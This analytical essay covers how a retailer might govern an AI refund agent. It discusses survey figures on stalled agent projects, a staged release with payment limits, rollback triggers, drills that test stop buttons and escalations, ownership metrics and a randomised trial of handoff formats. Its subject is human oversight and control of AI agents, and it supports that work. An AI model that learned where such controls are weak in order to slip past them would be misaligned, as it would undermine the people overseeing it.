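Articles about agents often cite a gloomier pair of figures, that 78% of enterprises have pilots and only 14% have reached production scale. The figures appear in Digital Applied's *AI Agent Scaling Gap March 2026* (2026), a company blog post about a survey of 650 technology leaders. Even if the figures are right, the companies that have pilots but haven't reached production scale haven't necessarily failed, since many may not have finished.

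Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) describes a survey of 4,625 IT leaders by the software company Confluent. The leading obstacles were a lack of skills and readiness (69%) and worries about unreliable or unpredictable models (68%). Confluent sells data infrastructure, so the headline's emphasis on data deserves some caution.

No survey with a stated method seems to have measured what share of stalled projects is due to unclear ownership. Digital Applied attributes 89% of failures to five causes combined, which doesn't show how much any one of them matters.

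The evidence that people are confused about ownership is better. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, 37% said AI had created confusion about who owns a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, asked more than 3,400 of them who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. The board or executives were the answer for 28%, the head of technology for 18% and the head of security for 13%, while 20% didn't know. Neither survey shows that the confusion stopped a project.

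*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, who described four recurring barriers: managing the agent's context, poor performance on a company's own material, unpredictable behaviour that is hard to sign off, and confidentiality. Unclear ownership wasn't among them. But the interviews were about software engineering, where the team that runs the agent often owns the code too, and the four barriers came from earlier work, so the study could have missed others.

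Unreliability probably stops more projects than unclear ownership does, but an assessor can more easily accept an unpredictable agent if she knows who will stop it. The consultancy Bain advises chief executives to settle who is personally accountable for an agent's serious mistakes, and says this "costs nothing and takes an afternoon." Writing down a name may take an afternoon, but giving that person the means to do the job takes longer and costs money.

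### Four ways to get an agent approved

In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 87% of managers said AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of those managers also said their organisation needed more effective approval and control.

**Limiting what the agent can do** gives the assessor less to examine. For example, the refund agent might be able to request refunds of up to £100 but not offer vouchers. Many companies already work like this. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The survey's respondents were 306 people who were building agents, so it is better evidence of how successful projects work than of how often projects fail. Reid and colleagues accept that narrow agents can be valuable, but the approach rules out most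 of what a general-purpose "digital worker" is for, though this matters little for refunds.

Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent could **submit its plan for each piece of work for approval**, so that nobody has to approve everything it might ever do. This suits unusual jobs, such as resolving a dispute with a supplier. For refunds, the retailer could approve one standard plan and let the agent use it a thousand times a day. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission requests, which suggests that people do read plans.

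A plan can still leave something out. "Approve the claim, book the courier, request payment" looks sensible, but following it would have lost the camera. An agent also changes its plan as it learns more, so software has to stop it whenever it departs from the approved version. If that happens often, the retailer ends up approving individual steps again.

**Approval should match risk.** The advisory firm Gartner (2026) sorts agents into four levels. Agents at the lowest level only read data, and those at the second draft work for people to carry out. At the third level, agents act after a person approves each action. At the highest, they act alone within limits while people review exceptions and overall results. Gartner argues that uniform controls give powerful agents too little supervision and slow down simple ones, which drives staff to build their own agents unofficially.

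The levels would work better at the retailer if they applied to individual actions instead of whole agents. The refund agent reads orders, writes to customers and requests money. If all of these actions were at the third level, a person would have to approve every order lookup. The retailer could instead add a level to each row of its table of owners.

In a staged release, the agent starts with little freedom and gains more as evidence builds up. Reid and colleagues compare this to training an apprentice, except that nobody can hold an agent accountable. The head of customer service therefore has to remain the owner at every stage, however good the agent's record becomes.

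The retailer should probably combine limits, risk levels and stages for the refund agent, and reserve plan approval for unusual jobs. Staged release lets the assessor approve a small first stage without predicting everything that follows.

### Releasing the refund agent

A staged release could look like this. Employees handle all the other refunds until the last stage.

| Stage | What the agents do | Largest refund | Daily limit | Test for moving on |
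|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Prepare 50 refunds a day for staff to pay | None | £0 | 600 refunds with no proposal to pay too early |
| 2. Pay with approval | Pay 50 a day after a person approves each one | £50 | £2,500 | 600 refunds with no request to pay too early, and a pass in every ownership drill |
| 3. Pay small refunds | Pay 200 a day, with software checks and a daily sample for people to review | £100 | £10,000 | 3,000 refunds with no wrong payment, and an average added delay under five minutes |
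| 4. Full service | Handle all 1,000 requests a day | £500 | £75,000 | Monthly review |

The payment system should enforce the limits, because an agent can misread a limit in its instructions. The last daily limit assumes refunds of about £60,000 on a normal day. The agents couldn't pay for a £400 camera until stage 4.

The number 600 comes from the original error rate of one in 200. If the agents still made errors that often, they would process 600 refunds without an error only about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, 3,000 refunds without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. At stage 2, the retailer has to count wrong requests as well as wrong payments. Otherwise, the count would miss errors that the reviewer caught, and the agents would look safer than they are.

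A rule that allows no errors is harsh. An agent that averages one error in 10,000 refunds, which would be excellent, still has a 26% chance of failing the stage 3 test through bad luck. The retailer could instead test about 4,750 refunds and allow one error, which would give equally strong evidence but take 24 working days instead of 15.

These calculations treat each refund as a separate test, which is only partly true for agents. Three thousand refunds for faulty kettles show almost nothing about how the agent would handle a lost parcel, or an order where the customer returns one item of two. The assessor should add a set of awkward cases in a test system and run each several times. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents which pass their own tests can still fail together, so the assessor needs to run these tests on the refund and payment agents together.

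Wrong refunds also take time to show up; the accountant found the missing camera after five weeks. If the retailer waits ten working days at the end of each of the first three stages for late collections and complaints, the whole release takes about 14 weeks. The agents can keep working at their current stage during each wait.

#### Going back a stage

The release plan also needs rules for returning an agent to an earlier stage. The refund agent could return to stage 2 whenever the vendor changes its model, someone changes the message format, or two wrong payments occur in a week.

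Many enterprises seem to withdraw agents after launch. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports figures from Sinch, a communications software company, showing that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an agent, rising to 81% among those with mature governance. The article attributes the higher share to these companies' ability to see when something breaks, but they may also run more agents. A rollback isn't always a sign of bad management, and an agent that moves back one stage can keep preparing refunds for staff to pay.

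Companies may be growing warier of the last stage. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August. A real drop that large in one month seems unlikely, and some of the difference may come from who answered each survey.

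### Ownership drills

The stage 2 test includes drills because a table of owners can look complete and still fail. Only 12% of the people ISACA polled said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. The retailer can run the following drills with its own orders and payment cards, so no customer is affected.

To test a broken handoff, an engineer sends the payment agent a refund with the collection condition missing. The agent should refuse the work and name the missing entry, and the head of customer service should still own the refund. The engineer then makes the agent reply "accepted" without creating a hold, which should trigger the timeout. Reid and colleagues suggest injecting other faults, including late replies, contradictory results and garbled messages. The aim is to learn whether the whole system contains the fault or makes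 it worse.

The assessor should test what happens when an owner is unavailable. This is easiest while the head of customer service is on holiday. The assessor sends her an urgent alert and times how long it takes for someone who can pause refunds to accept it. That person should then actually pause the agent, because this step often reveals that a deputy's access never worked. In a more thorough test, the assessor marks her as a former employee in a copy of the staff records, then checks that her manager becomes the owner and that alerts no longer go to her inbox.

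To test **an expired escalation**, the retailer should ask a reviewer to ignore a test case. The case should move up to the next person at each deadline while the £400 stays where it is. The retailer should repeat this late on a Friday. It should also try a case where doing nothing is dangerous, such as a run of refunds to one new bank account, because a drill that tests only holds would miss a default that someone had set the wrong way round.

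To test whether staff can **reconstruct a past case**, the retailer gives two employees who weren't involved the logs of an old refund and one hour to work out what happened, who authorised it, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have stepped in. Reid and colleagues would score their accuracy, the time they took, the handoffs they missed and how confident they felt. In ISACA's poll, 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident, but this is an opinion rather than a test result. If the retailer uses a case it planted, it knows the right answer and can find out whether its staff are confident but wrong.

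To test the stop button, the head of customer service presses it and somebody times how long the agents keep acting. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. At the retailer, about 42 refunds would go out in an hour.

Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and a failed drill should lead to a repair instead of a reprimand. Drills are good at finding faults, but passing them is weak evidence that there are none. Even after ten successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

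### Measuring gaps and delay

Drills happen only a few times a year, so the retailer also needs figures from ordinary work. The consultancy Deloitte proposes several measures but gives no values for them. They include the share of agents with an assigned owner, the time it takes to revoke an agent's access and the share of high-impact decisions with an audit trail. The retailer could use six measures, five of ownership and one of speed.

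| Measure | How to calculate it | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a reachable owner | Share of actions whose owner or deputy would answer a test call within 15 minutes | Apparently none; Deloitte proposes a similar measure |
| Time to acceptance | Time from offering a refund to finance until the payment system shows the money on hold | Apparently none for agents |
| Expired escalations | Share of escalated cases that nobody answers by the deadline | Apparently none for agents; nobody opened 18.1% of the alerts in Houston |
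| Seeded errors caught | Share of planted false refunds that reviewers refuse | 13.6% for dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment |
| Time to stop an agent | Time from the decision to stop until the last action by the agent or its sub-agents | Estimates from ISACA's poll, not timings |
| Delay added per task | Extra time per refund, leaving out the wait for the courier | Review time only, 16 to 39 seconds per request in Hossain and colleagues' experiment |

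The published figures come from experiments, opinion polls or hospitals, so the retailer can't use them as a baseline. It will have to use its own first month instead.

The first measure requires actually calling the listed owners. If nobody in finance answers at night and a quarter of payments go out then, a quarter of payments have no reachable owner, even though every row in the table names one.

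An average can hide long delays. If 50 refunds wait two hours each and the other 950 don't wait at all, the average delay is six minutes, even though no refund waits six minutes. The retailer should also report the wait that only one refund in 100 exceeds. When measuring time to acceptance, the retailer has to include offers that finance never accepted, or the figures will leave out the slowest cases.

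People can also improve any one of these numbers without improving the work. Customer service could eliminate expired escalations by never escalating a case, and finance could cut its time to acceptance by accepting every case without checking it. The operations director should therefore review expired escalations alongside the number of cases escalated, and acceptance times alongside the number of refunds that later went wrong.

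### A trial of the handoff record

If the retailer compares wrong refunds before and after it introduces the handoff record, any difference could have another cause, such as the vendor improving its model in the same month. Most hospital studies of handoffs have the same weakness. The retailer can avoid it by having software choose the message format at random for each refund, as long as the agents carry no memory from one refund to the next. This is harder in a hospital because a doctor who has learned I-PASS can't forget it for the next patient.

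Half of the refunds would go to finance with the free-text message the agents use now, and the other half with the handoff record. In both groups, the payment system would still check the courier's record before releasing money, so the retailer wouldn't lose any cameras in the trial. An error would be a request to pay that reached this check before the conditions were met.

Software would check every refund for errors by comparing the order, courier and payment records. Auditors who didn't know which format the agents had used would settle unclear cases. The count has to include refunds that finance refused or that got stuck, because a format could otherwise look safe only because its difficult refunds were never completed. The retailer would also keep the same model version throughout.

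The number of refunds needed depends on how large an improvement the retailer wants to detect. If p₁ is the error rate with free text and p₂ the rate with the record, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. With a free-text error rate of one in 200, the formula gives these results.

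| Fall in errors | Refunds in each group | Length of trial at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 3,500 | 7 days |
| Half | 9,400 | 19 days |
| 23%, as in the nine-hospital study of I-PASS | 52,300 | 105 days |

Planning for a fall of half seems reasonable. The required field targets the exact omission behind the camera refund, so its effect should be large. A smaller effect might not justify the work of maintaining the form.

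The trial also has to show that the record doesn't slow refunds down. The retailer could decide beforehand to accept an average slowdown of at most five minutes. If handling times vary with a standard deviation of two hours, the trial needs about 9,000 refunds in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a slowdown that large if the record causes none. The 9,400 refunds would therefore be just enough to answer both questions.

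If the groups share one review queue and the record causes more escalations, the extra cases will also delay refunds in the free-text group, and the delay caused by the record will look smaller than it is. Each group needs its own reviewers, who could swap groups every few days so that one quick reviewer doesn't skew the result.

The trial could include a third group whose messages contain everything in the record, but written as ordinary prose. If these messages worked as well as the record, the retailer would learn that the benefit came from the added information rather than its format. The third group would bring the total to about 28,000 refunds, or four weeks, plus slightly more to allow for the extra comparisons.

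Experiments on agent handoffs have mostly used invented tasks or software repairs, so even a four-week trial on real refunds would be worth publishing. The trial would test only the message, not the effect of naming an owner. The retailer can't name an owner for a random half of its refunds, because the head of customer service would know about her new duties and would probably apply them to the other half.

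Testing the whole arrangement, with owners, deputies and escalation rules, would therefore mean randomly assigning entire companies. Refunds within one company tend to go wrong in the same way, so each one adds less information. If every company contributed 1,000 refunds and differences between companies explained only a thousandth of the variation in errors, the trial would need twice as many refunds as one that assigned refunds individually, or about 19 companies in each group. An industry association or a platform vendor with many customers could organise that, but a single retailer could not.
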